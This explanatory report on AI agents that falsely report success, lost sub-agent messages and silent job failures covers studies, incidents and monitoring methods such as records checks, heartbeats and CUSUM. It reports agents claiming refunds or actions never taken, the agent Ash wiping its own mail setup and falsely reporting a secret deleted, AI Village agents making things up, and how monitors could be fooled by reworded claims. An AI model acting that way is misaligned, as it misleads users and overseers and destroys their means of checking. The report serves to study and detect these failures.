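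An agent can use version checks to learn that software has changed, but not whether the change affects its task. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. In one of them, Python's `sum()` became more accurate, so new totals no longer matched those already stored in a ledger, although every call succeeded. Models and people who adapt a program to such a change normally test it on typical inputs. In the study, these tests missed 41.0% of the wrong repairs in a fixed set, and adding one input chosen from the release note reduced this to 6.5%. The extra input helped less when GPT-5.6 Luna wrote whole programs, reducing the share of its wrong programs that passed from 71.3% to 48.1%.

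A web service may change without publishing a new version number. An agent can detect this by replaying an old call and comparing the new reply with the old one, as *ProbeID* (2026) did with MCP tools over periods of up to 77 days. Seven tools had drifted. The replay also revealed a change in a file tool's list of permitted folders, but the computer running the test caused it. A tool that reports current conditions gave a different reply every time, as it should. Because replies can differ harmlessly, the benchmark in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* includes harmless changes and penalizes monitors that flag them.

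## Agents that report success when the records show none

People who give an agent a task read its final message but rarely its tool results. If the agent reports that a refund has gone through, they close the case. An error or an admission of failure would prompt someone to investigate, but a false report of success gives them no reason to. Monitoring software that relies on what the agent writes has the same weakness.

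Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent states that a task is complete but the recorded state shows that it isn't. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either.

### A broken tool or an action never taken

When an agent reports a refund that the records don't show, the customer can't tell from the message whether the payment system lost the request or the agent never sent it. The payment system needs fixing in the first case and the agent in the second. The log of tool calls and the record usually show which happened.

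| Log of tool calls | Record afterwards | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No refund call | No refund | The agent never acted |
| A refund call that returned an error | No refund | The agent ignored a loud failure |
| A refund call that returned success | No refund | The payment system failed silently, or the refund is still in a queue |
| A refund call that returned success | A refund to the wrong customer | The agent gave the wrong details |

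Some agents answer without calling the tools a task requires, whereas the Gemini CLI agent that lost a user's files did run its commands. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed tools that tasks required and found that agents often answered anyway, sometimes correctly. In 91 of 100 such cases checked by hand, the agent had called none of the required tools. The paper suggests that models may have memorised the answers from public datasets, so even a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent did the work.

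*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents in a simulated physical world and found many reports of success before any progress. It is hard to tell why. The model may have misjudged the situation, or it may report success as a default way to end the task. Some agents made the opposite mistake. InternVL3.5-38B, for example, reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them.

### How often it happens

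Most of Advani's data comes from tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. It compares the final state of each conversation with the correct one. Advani collected 9,876 conversations by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and sorted the 1,730 failures by the wording of the agent's last message. He counted a message as a false success if it had phrases such as "successfully" or "has been", as an honest failure if it had phrases such as "I cannot", and as ambiguous if it had both kinds or neither. Labels assigned by hand to 200 messages matched this sorting for 91.5% of them.

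| Setting | Conversations | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of failures. False success occurred in about one in ten of all conversations in the airline and retail settings and one in 270 in telecom.

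The share of failures reported as successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's written reasoning tended to include arguments that an action should have worked, without any check of whether it had. This pattern comes from only one reasoning model. A model with a high share may also produce few false reports of success if it rarely fails.

The other 1,879 runs come from AppWorld, where coding agents do chores in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", so their status was uninformative, and Advani left them out. The other two wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a status. According to the published counts, they wrote "success" 2,014 times and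 were wrong 1,425 times, or 71%. They ran on old models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so current agents may do much better.

False claims of success made up a larger share of failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure.

### Does the customer catch the error in telecom?

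In the airline and retail settings, only the agent can change the records, but in telecom the customer acts too. According to *τ²-Bench* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the agent works with the phone company's customer records while the simulated customer operates a phone, using 15 tools that change it and 15 that read its state. For example, the agent might ask the customer to turn off airplane mode. If the agent then says the problem is solved, the customer can check the phone and object if it isn't.

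This is the kind of end-to-end check that Saltzer and colleagues recommended, and it could explain why false success is so rare in the telecom setting. But that setting differs in other ways, some of which could produce the same gap.

Even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the telecom total would be 21%, less than half the airline figure. The phrase lists may miss some false successes in telecom because they include many words about refunds and bookings. A false "your data should work now" would match neither list and count as ambiguous.

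Errors in the benchmark's answers are harder to rule out. *MAD-OPD* (2026) mentions a release of tau2-bench with more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks and none to telecom. If the benchmark's answer to a task was wrong, an agent that did the job properly and said so would count as a false success. It isn't clear whether Advani's conversations predate the fixes. The telecom tasks may also suit the agents better, since the agents failed 11% of them, compared with 22% in the other two settings.

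The customer's role is a plausible explanation for the large gap, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because there is only one such setting and it produced only 15 false successes. A direct test would keep the telecom tasks but stop the customer from reading the phone's state. If false success then rose towards 45%, the customer's feedback would be the main cause.

### Why AI judges missed it

A common way to monitor agents is to have a second language model read each conversation and judge whether the agent did the job. Advani tested five such judges and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one.

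For example, a judge might give two false successes suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and two real successes scores of 0.4 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a false success with a real one. The judge gives the false success the higher score in three of them (the exception is 0.3 against 0.4), so its AUROC is 0.75. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing would average 0.5.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, achieved the best result on tau2-bench, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message. When given the full conversation and the benchmark's list of expected actions, it scored 0.63. It had the information to compare the expected actions with the log, but evidently didn't use it well.

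Advani's explanation is that the judges treat confident closing language as evidence of success. They did rate honest failures as far more suspicious than false successes. But confident language can't be the whole explanation, because real successes often end confidently too, and removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. All five judges (Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) are well behind today's best models, which might do better.

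On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54. The judges saw only which functions the agent had called and, in some cases, the task. They did not see what the calls returned. Jeffries's experiment with the historical archive suggests this information matters, since the checkers there rejected every false answer once they had the missing facts.

### What the simple classifiers learned

Advani also trained classifiers that count words and pairs of words in a transcript and learn which ones are associated with false success. One of them reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that weren't in the training data. That classifier takes about a millisecond per conversation, compared with four seconds for a judge. Unlike the judges, it had labelled examples to learn from.

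At the benchmark's rates, about 70 of every 1,000 conversations that end in either real or false success would be false successes. If people review the 100 that the classifier ranks as most suspicious, they will catch about 50 of the 70, and the other 50 or so will be false alarms.

Advani reports that the best judge would find only 13% of false successes at the same rate of review, compared with 72% for the classifier. This comparison understates the judge's relative performance because the published figures imply that nearly half of its test cases were false successes. In such a sample, even a perfect monitor that flags 10% of cases can find only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false success is, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the better comparison.

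The classifier scored 0.95 on AppWorld at separating false successes from honest failures, but a monitor can already do that by reading the status field. The score doesn't show that a classifier can tell a false success from a true one. It does show that false successes and honest failures differ. Agents that falsely claimed success had often only read data before finishing, while agents that admitted failure had often repeated a failed attempt to change something.

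Removing the classifier's 30 most influential words and phrases barely changed its score on tau2-bench, and the classifier still worked well without the closing message. These results suggest that it had learned more than the phrases Advani used for labelling.

How well it would work on a new model or in a new business is less certain.

| What was new in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model | 0.91 |
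| The tasks | 0.83 |
| The generation of models (trained on 2024 models, tested on later ones) | 0.73 |
| The business (airline to retail, or the reverse) | 0.67 |

The first figure probably overstates the classifier's performance, because it had seen other models attempt the same tasks. The 0.73 is a better guide to how well it would work over time. A company could retrain it. The simplest classifier recovered to 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business.

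Training an agent against the classifier would be a harder test. Advani approximated this by having GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures so that they claimed success. The database was unchanged, so all 50 conversations were now false successes, but the classifier flagged only 10. A developer who penalised an agent whenever the classifier flagged it might well teach the agent to reword its false claims while still leaving tasks such as refunds undone.

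### False reports that spread

An agent's report may also become evidence for other agents, or for the same agent later. In the AI Village, agents condense their memories into summaries and read them at the start of each session. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how a summary can keep a line such as "I verified before reporting" but lose the doubts attached to it. In the next session, the agent then treats the work as checked. In a similar case, the agents recorded a polite rejection from the charity Heifer International as a sign of interest in their benefits website, and eventually told other organisations that Heifer's teams used the site.

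Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes a search of 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning. In 64 cases, an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so, for instance by reporting an action it never took. Agents also made false claims without expressing any such intention, so looking for signs of deliberate deception would miss many false reports. Tekofsky warns against treating these examples as rates.

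Suspicion of false reports can cause mistakes. In November 2025, the Village's Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked on its blog for a reader's comment it meant to answer, couldn't find it, and announced its fourth "false completion" of the day. The comment was on Claude Opus 4.5's blog, and Opus had already answered it. Sonnet's announcement made Opus doubt that it had. Opus opened a form for writing a new reply, took the empty form as proof that it had never replied, and posted a second answer. The post's main page showed both replies.

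*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a more damaging case. In the study, 20 researchers tried to make agents misbehave. One gave an agent called Ash, which she didn't own, a fictional password to keep secret, and later asked Ash to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she twice approved a plan to wipe its own mail setup, Ash did so and falsely reported that the secret was gone.

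The owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website, proton.me, and the email was still there. Ash had deleted its own access to the mailbox, which was the easiest way to check whether the email was gone. It could have looked at the website before reporting success, or said that it could no longer tell. The next day, it published a post saying that "Nuclear options work". Another agent later repeated the false claim as fact when it put Ash on a list of offenders for having "accessed and deleted confidential information".

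### Comparing the records before and after

The owner learned what had happened by checking the mailbox instead of the report. ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, automates this kind of check. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a customer who wants a quiet hotel room. The agent says it has added the request, but the field in the booking is still empty.

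The software stores what the records contain before the run and what they should contain afterwards. When the agent finishes, the software reads the records again through a route that the agent can't use. The table applies this check to two invented runs of the hotel booking in which the agent reports success.

| Record | Before | Required after | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special requests | none | quiet room | none | quiet room |
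| Support ticket | open | solved | solved | solved |
| Check-out date | 9 October | 9 October | 9 October | 8 October |

In run A, the agent closed the ticket, but the promised change is missing. In run B, the agent added the request but also shortened the stay. Reading back only the special requests would reveal the error in A but not the one in B. ThinkingBox detects both because it compares a checksum of the whole database with the expected one.

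Microsoft's benchmark contains 507 such workflows in five fictional businesses, and each model attempts each one 20 times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) also gives results for newer models. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 66.5% of attempts. It completed 241 workflows every time, 160 only some of the time, and 106 never. A company therefore can't check a workflow once and trust later reports of success.

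Li and colleagues also examined 79,853 failed attempts to see how many would have looked successful without the records. In 85%, the agent ended the conversation normally. In 67%, it had also called a tool that changes records, and its last tool result contained no error. A monitor that relied on these signs would have passed those attempts. Not all of them were false reports, because an agent that refuses a request can also end the conversation normally.

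Many of the failures began with an error that the agent could see. In one, an employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for permission to make changes. The tool returned an error because he already had access, but the agent told him, "I've updated your access accordingly." The agent should have removed his read-only access before granting the new permission. The records contained 12 access entries instead of the expected 13.

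*STAGE-Claw* (2026) found that 95.4% of unsuccessful runs had missing, incomplete or misdirected changes to calendars, notes, emails and similar records, even though the agents often produced plausible intermediate work.

A records check is also a safer training target than a classifier that reads closing messages, because an agent can't pass the check by rewording its message. When Li and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model for reaching the right final records, its success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%.

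Reading and comparing records takes little computation because it needs no language model. Most of the effort goes into deciding what the records should contain. People inspected every ThinkingBox workflow individually, and the benchmark leaves out tasks with several defensible outcomes. A company can't work out the correct records in advance for every customer request.

The harness can still compare the records with the agent's claim. If the airline's agent reports a refund of $686, the harness can look for a new refund of that amount to that customer. This requires a copy of the records from before the conversation, because an earlier refund of $686 could otherwise pass for the new one. This check would catch a false report, but not an agent that truthfully reports a refund it shouldn't have given.

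Unintended changes are harder to catch in a live system than in ThinkingBox, where each attempt has its own copy of the database. They appeared in 43% of the failed ThinkingBox attempts. In a real company, other people change records while the agent works, so comparing the entire database would raise constant false alarms. The harness could instead check only the changes made through the agent's account, if the system records who made each change.

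Correct records don't prove that the agent followed the rules, either. Cao and colleagues, cited by Advani, found that agents broke required procedures in 27% to 78% of reported successes on an earlier version of tau2-bench, for instance by skipping a check. In 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox workflows, an agent passes if the records are right, even if it tells the customer something false.

The comparison also works only if the records capture the effect. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) trained detectors to find false successes by simulated robot arms. In an object-transfer task, detectors using data from the arm's joints found 97% of them, because a failure changed the load on the arm. In an insertion task, detectors using joint data found only 65%, while those using a camera found 94%.

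## Sub-agents and scheduled jobs that stop without an error

The records check in the last case begins when an agent reports that it has finished. If the agent stops halfway, or finishes but its report never arrives, nobody knows when to check the records. This can happen when one agent hands work to another, or when a timer starts an agent while nobody is watching.

### Two reviewers that had finished

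A parent agent can start sub-agents, which each do part of the job and report back. *Your subagent finished*, by rulestack, describes a job in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, where two sub-agents had to review work before publication. The parent session received nothing from them, so rulestack assumed they were unresponsive, fell back on self-review and published. Both verdicts arrived together hours later.

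Both reviewers had finished long before. One had written its verdict as ordinary text, which went only into its own transcript, because a sub-agent of this type can reach its parent only by calling a messaging tool. It later wrote the verdict again, remarking that the earlier message might not have arrived. The other reviewer called the tool and got a success reply, but the system holds such messages until the parent's current turn ends, and that turn lasted for hours. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams of agents as experimental, with known limitations in how they coordinate tasks.

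The transcripts were already on disk. Reading them took five minutes and turned up two findings the self-review had missed, including a factual error that was already public. rulestack now tells every reviewer to write its verdict to an agreed file, which the parent can open mid-turn. If the parent needs the verdict before continuing, it makes a call that waits for the sub-agent and returns the verdict.

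Other tools have failed to deliver the notification itself. In *v1.0.5 regression*, vbomfim (2026) tested GitHub's Copilot CLI. Finished sub-agents appeared in the task list, but the model got no notice in any of three tests. With the previous version, the notice arrived in both tests. Five tests are few, but the machine and the model stayed the same, so the update is the likely cause. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, sent the completion signal through the memory of a single process, so it couldn't reach a parent in another process. Wu Long reports in *When Your Sub-Agent Finishes But Nobody Hears It* that the parent waited for hours.

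The order of two steps can also cause a silent stop. *fix: queue fallback notification when parent notification delivery fails (fixes #2627)* (MoerAI, 2026) describes a program that marked a task as completed before notifying the parent. If the notification failed, the parent stayed stuck on "waiting for background agents". The proposed fix queues a second notification.

Asking for the status doesn't always help. In *Bug*, a user of Google's Antigravity reports that finished commands still showed as "RUNNING" however often the agent asked, although the user could see their output in the terminal. As with the lost files, the agent needed another way to get the result. In *I think Cursor is having issues seeing results from Subagent reviews*, the user pasted the finished reports into the parent agent's conversation by hand.

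### What "succeeded" means for a nightly run

Claude Code can also start an agent in the cloud on a schedule. Each finished run is marked Succeeded, Failed or Cancelled. According to Anthropic's documentation, these outcomes describe "how the session ended, not whether Claude completed the work". Blocked network requests and missing tools show up only in the transcript.

Suppose an agent reads a project's new bug reports every night, labels them, and posts a summary in Slack. The example is invented, but its outcomes are based on the documentation.

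| What happened overnight | Outcome of the run | Summary in Slack |
|---|---|---|
| The agent labelled 14 reports | Succeeded | yes |
| There were no new reports, so it posted nothing | Succeeded | no |
| The Slack connection was missing | Succeeded | no |
| The agent is waiting for somebody to approve an action | none yet | no |
| The GitHub connection had expired, so the run never started | none | no |

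In four of the five rows, the team finds no summary in the morning, and only one of the four is harmless. The expired connection can do lasting damage, because the task skips its runs until somebody reconnects GitHub and turns itself off after 72 hours. The documentation gives "why did my nightly review do nothing this morning?" as a sample question for the tool that reads past logs, but somebody has to notice the missing summary before asking it.

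The easiest improvement is to have the agent post every night, even if the message is "0 new reports", so that a missing summary is always worth investigating. Aident's *Claude Code Scheduled Task Didn't Run?* similarly recommends that scheduled runs leave a receipt. A run without its final receipt counts as incomplete even if the interface shows success. An agent may falsely report success in a receipt it writes itself, so the harness should write the receipt after checking the result.

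### Slow or dead

A parent agent that receives no message can't tell whether the sub-agent has crashed, is still working, or has finished and sent a message that was lost. Foojay's *When an agent dies after saying yes* (2026) describes a manager program that assigns a PDF-to-text conversion to the worker with the lowest time estimate. The worker accepts, and then the operating system kills it. Because messages pass through a shared stream, no connection breaks and the manager gets no error.

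Even when an agent receives an error, the error is a poor guide to its cause. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disturbed the network in 3,600 runs and recorded what the receiving agents observed. Timeouts came from lost packets, irregular delays, temporary breaks in the network and connection resets, among other causes. Of the runs with the same fixed delay, 58.3% produced a late message and 41.7% a timeout.

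The standard theory is Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996). A failure detector gives each process a list of the other processes it suspects of having crashed. Chandra and Toueg judge detectors by two properties:

- **Completeness:** every process that crashes eventually ends up on the list and stays there.
- **Accuracy:** processes that are still running stay off the list.

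A detector can easily be complete by suspecting every process, or accurate by suspecting none, but no detector can guarantee both if messages can take any length of time. A complete detector must give up on a dead process after some period of silence, and a slow process might stay silent for just as long. Li's proof about late payments uses the same kind of argument.

Chandra and Toueg therefore allow the detector to make mistakes. They prove that processes can still agree on a decision if most of them keep running and the others eventually stop suspecting at least one running process for good. A detector can work towards the second condition by lengthening its deadline whenever a process it suspected turns out to be alive. If delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, the deadline eventually exceeds it and the false suspicions stop. The detector still catches crashed processes because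 they never answer.

An agent should treat its suspicion that a sub-agent has stopped as provisional. For example, a parent agent can start a second reviewer after an hour of silence and still read the first reviewer's verdict if it arrives.

This theory is about crashes, and an agent that has posted nothing all night may not have crashed. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) lists random packet loss, unreliable disk access and memory leaks among the partial faults that Huang and colleagues call gray failures. Ryan Huang and Ze Li of Microsoft Azure argued in a 2024 talk that the major breakdowns in cloud systems tend to come from such faults and not from clean crashes. An agent that calls the same broken tool all night is similar. Its process is running and answers every health check, so a crash detector correctly reports no crash, but the team still has no summary.

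### Heartbeats and deadlines

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals, so that a missing message raises an alarm. What a heartbeat proves depends on when the program sends it.

| When the harness sends the heartbeat | What its arrival shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every minute, on a timer | The harness is running | An agent stuck in a loop |
| When the session ends | The session ended | A session that posted nothing |
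| After finding tonight's summary in Slack | The summary exists | A summary with wrong content |

Only the last of these is much use for the nightly job. The harness looks up the message in Slack, checks its date, and sends the heartbeat to a monitor. The monitor should run on a different machine, since otherwise one power cut could stop both. If the agent starts at 2:07 and normally needs 20 minutes, the monitor could raise the alarm at 3:00. A job that takes all night needs heartbeats along the way, for instance after each file the harness checks.

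The manager in Foojay's example sets a deadline of twice the worker's estimate plus 30 seconds, so a two-second job gets 34 seconds and a ten-minute job gets 20.5 minutes. The manager stores the deadline in a database because a timer in its own memory would be lost if it crashed. It checks for overdue jobs once a second and makes them available for reassignment.

The original worker may only have been slow, in which case two results arrive. Each assignment therefore has an attempt number, and the database accepts a result only from the current worker on the current attempt. A false alarm then does little harm because it repeats just one conversion. If the job were a payment, the second worker would also need the idempotency key described earlier.

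If the time estimate is too short, this system can restart a job forever. For example, if every worker estimates ten minutes for a half-hour job, each one loses the job after 20 and a half minutes and the next one starts over. Lengthening the deadline after each failed attempt, as in Chandra and Toueg's theory, would let one of them finish.

Restarting the manager caused another kind of false alarm. The manager used to check for overdue jobs before reading the results that had arrived while it was down, so it reran finished jobs. It now waits five seconds before checking, which usually gives it time to read those results.

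### How late is too late

With frequent heartbeats, a monitor can learn from experience how late is unusual. The phi-accrual detector, which Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues published in 2004, records the gaps between past heartbeats and estimates the probability that the next one would arrive even later than now if the sender were healthy. It converts that probability into a level of suspicion:

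φ = −log₁₀(probability that a heartbeat would arrive this late)

A φ of 3 means that a process that is still running has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going this long without a heartbeat. If the gaps between heartbeats follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds, φ reaches 3 about 75 seconds after the last heartbeat.

| Alarm when φ reaches | Silence before the alarm | False alarms from a healthy sender |
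|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 seconds | 144 a day |
| 3 | 75 seconds | 1.4 a day |
| 5 | 81 seconds | one every 69 days |

In this example, waiting six more seconds makes false alarms rare instead of daily. Real networks usually produce more very long delays than a normal distribution predicts, so the actual number of false alarms would be higher.

The detector adapts to how much the sender's timing varies. If the standard deviation were 20 seconds instead of 5, φ would reach 3 only after 122 seconds. A parent could also respond differently at different levels of φ, looking at a sub-agent's transcript at φ = 1, which takes little work, and starting a replacement only at φ = 5.

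A monitor that learns how long to wait from past heartbeats needs many of them. A nightly job sends one a day, so after a month the monitor has about 30 gaps, far too few to estimate how long a 1-in-1,000 gap would be. A fixed deadline is better for such a job.

### A gradual loss

Sometimes part of the work stops while the rest continues. For example, an agent that sends orders might normally get 20 confirmations a day, but only 8 after one supplier's mail server starts rejecting the agent's messages. Heartbeats and deadlines for the agent's own run don't reveal this, and neither would an alarm set to go off below 5 confirmations. A single day with 8 confirmations might also just be a slow day.

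CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up the shortfalls. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Each day the monitor takes the expected number, subtracts an allowance for normal variation and the number that arrived, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + 20 − 5 − *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of confirmations on day *t*, 5 is the allowance, and the alarm goes off when *S* reaches 30. On a normal day the monitor adds 20 − 5 − 20 = −5, so the total stays at or near zero. If only 8 confirmations arrive each day, it adds 7 a day. Starting from zero, the total rises to 7, 14, 21, 28 and then 35, which sets off the alarm on day five.

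The next table varies the allowance and the alarm level. Its false-alarm figures are approximate and assume that confirmations arrive independently at an average of 20 a day (a Poisson distribution).

| Allowance | Alarm level | Fall to 8 a day | Fall to 14 a day | False alarms by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | day 1 | day 3 | every six weeks |
| 2 | 30 | day 3 | day 8 | every ten years |
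| 5 | 10 | day 2 | day 10 | every four years |
| 5 | 30 | day 5 | day 30 | practically never |

Real confirmations don't arrive independently, so an alarm level of 30 with an allowance of 5 is not as overcautious as it looks on these figures. A two-day holiday with 4 confirmations a day adds 22 to the total, which is enough to set off an alarm at 10 but not at 30. If the monitor's expected count were reduced on holidays, it could use a lower alarm level and catch the fault sooner.

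The allowance also sets the smallest loss that the monitor can reliably detect. With an allowance of 5, a permanent fall from 20 orders a day to 15 adds nothing to the total, so a quarter of the orders could go missing for years and only chance variation would raise an alarm. The method also needs an accurate baseline. If the mail server was already rejecting messages when somebody measured the "normal" 20, the baseline includes that loss.

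### Lost and altered messages between agents

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, also deliberately injected 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems, each tested with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code, Camel shops on a simulated website, and Table-Critic answers questions about tables. They changed the agents' instructions, rewrote their outputs or sent their messages to the wrong place. They then measured robustness, which is the share of tasks a system still solved with a fault, out of those it had solved without one.

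Misrouted messages did little harm in MetaGPT, the only system in which Jia and colleagues could test them. The researchers copied messages repeatedly, returned them to their sender, or sent them to agents they didn't concern. MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its successes because ordinary code discards duplicates and passes on only messages from relevant agents, without needing a language model to notice the problem.

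When the injector removed essential information from an agent's output, Camel's robustness was about 67%, while MetaGPT's stayed above 90% because its agents share a pool of all messages, where a later agent can look up what is missing. Some of Camel's loss may be due to chance. It solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks without injected faults and attempted each task only once, so even a second fault-free run would probably have failed some of the tasks the first one solved.

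The worst results came from telling agents to trust each other. Table-Critic has a judge that checks answers and sends bad ones back for correction. Jia and colleagues told the judge to accept every answer, and then they inserted errors into the answers. Robustness fell to 6% with GPT-5, which followed the instruction, but only to 71% with DeepSeek-V3, which often ignored it. A parent agent that accepts whatever its sub-agents report is behaving as the judge was told to.

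The parent in rulestack's case seemed to be facing the loss of a whole message, which none of these 15 faults causes. Zhou and colleagues did test such losses, using 100 tasks that included web shopping, programming and office work, with three models and three arrangements of agents. Each fault occurred at one of three points: the request to a worker, the observation that a tool returned, or the handover of evidence to the agent that checks or decides. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task.

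A failure counted as silent if the agents carried on after the fault with no immediate rejection or stop. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the share depended heavily on the fault.

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Old evidence sent again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost entirely, or past its deadline | 0% |

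A lost message was almost always noticeable because the workflow's next step couldn't run without it. When only part of the evidence was missing, the next agent still had a readable message and usually continued. This matches the RetryRealistic experiment, where receiving half the data led to more invented answers than receiving a plain refusal. Unlike the step that needed the lost message, rulestack's parent could run without the verdicts, so it continued when they were missing.

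Some of these failures had correct answers. In one run, a message lacked three required pieces of evidence, but the verifier accepted it anyway. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence didn't support it. That standard is reasonable for a system meant to check its work, though the 80.2% would look better to a user who only wants the answer.

The arrangement of the agents mattered far more than the model. In two arrangements, evidence had only one route to the final decision, and about 3% of faulted runs succeeded. In the third, which Zhou and colleagues call "Flat", the worker also sent its evidence directly to the deciding agent, and 53.0% succeeded. Switching to this arrangement turned 19% to 27% of failed runs into successes, compared with at most 4.5% for switching models.

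The second route helped only if the fault occurred after the worker had produced the evidence. If the original request was lost, the worker had no evidence to send by any route.

Agents could sometimes recover from a lost observation by looking again. In 110 runs of website administration tasks, the fault removed one observation. The agents later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

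Adding a second route mostly removes loud failures. In a matched comparison, 94.6% of runs failed with a single chain of agents and 32.1% failed with the Flat arrangement, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs. Silent failures made up just over half of those that remained, so a team that adds a second route will have fewer failures, but a larger share of them will be silent.

Zhou and colleagues then tried two kinds of protection. The first, resending messages and discarding duplicates, fixed lost and repeated messages. The second, checking the evidence and fetching it again from the source, fixed incomplete or altered content. Of 106 failures, the first method fixed 68% and the second fixed the other 32%, with no overlap. Resending corrupted evidence did not help because the copy had the same error. When the fault also affected every recovery route, none of the 18 test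 runs succeeded.

Checking the evidence first and refetching it only when something was missing saved two web requests per fault-free run, compared with refetching it every time. The success rate was the same.

The hierarchical arrangement was among the worst in Zhou and colleagues' tests, which seems to conflict with an earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. When researchers in that study put mistakes into agents' messages, a hierarchical structure lost only 5.5% of its performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two others. But the two hierarchical designs have little in common. In the earlier study, one agent directs two others, who also talk to each other and so may catch each other's mistakes, whereas Zhou and colleagues' supervisor depends on a single message from a single worker.

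All these experiments start with a message that an agent tried to send. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that an agent may also fail to contact another when it should, which leaves no trace in the conversation log. It suggests asking an agent to explain what it knows about the task and comparing its answer with the other agents' accounts. Checking the log against a list of expected messages would serve the same purpose, and ordinary code could do it.

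### What operators can and cannot see

Operators of deployed agents often lack the information that these methods need. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects such difficulties for NIST, the US standards agency. It draws on three workshops held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers.

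Their categories separate operational monitoring, which checks whether the infrastructure provides a consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. A green light on a dashboard tends to merge the two. A gray failure can pass the operational check and fail the functional one, as when a nightly agent's sessions all end normally but its summaries never appear.

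Operators can often measure their own servers directly, but when a system runs on many machines, even its logs are scattered across them. According to one source, nobody can record the state of every agent at the same instant because messages take time to arrive. A log may therefore show that a parent agent is waiting and its sub-agent has finished, but not whether the sub-agent's completion notice is still on its way. Companies that develop, host and provide AI systems each have only part of the information, and privacy law or contracts may keep them from sharing activity logs.

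Judging whether the work was right is even harder, because correct answers to compare with are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants also asked whether anyone had established a baseline before monitoring began, and how large a deviation should trigger a review. In the CUSUM example, the baseline is 20, and the 5 and the 30 determine how large a deviation triggers a review. An operator needs all three numbers to use the method.

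User complaints can fill some of the gap, but participants warned that people ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. That bias can help with detecting faults, because an operator wants to hear from a team that didn't receive its nightly summary. The team can only report the problem if it knows a summary was due.

Rao and colleagues draw on practitioners' accounts and existing literature, but they didn't measure how often poor visibility lets a failure through. One participant complained that it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. That complaint applies to every alarm described here, however well its threshold is chosen. If the nightly job's 3:00 alarm goes to a mailbox that nobody reads, both the failure and the alarm go unnoticed.

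## An agent that wrongly decided its computer was sabotaged: Gemini 2.5 Pro

For more than a year, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept reporting faults in a computer that mostly worked. It joined the AI Village, an experiment with AI agents, in April 2025. It has its own Linux computer, which it operates mostly by looking at the screen and clicking. In July 2025 it reported that it was stuck in a broken machine, and by June 2026 it had concluded that a hostile intelligence was sabotaging it.

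Brief false alarms are common. In Kraishan's study, agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool call had worked. Those trials were short, separate tasks, but an agent in the Village carries a memory file from one session to the next and can build on a wrong diagnosis for months.

### Misclicks in a T-shirt shop

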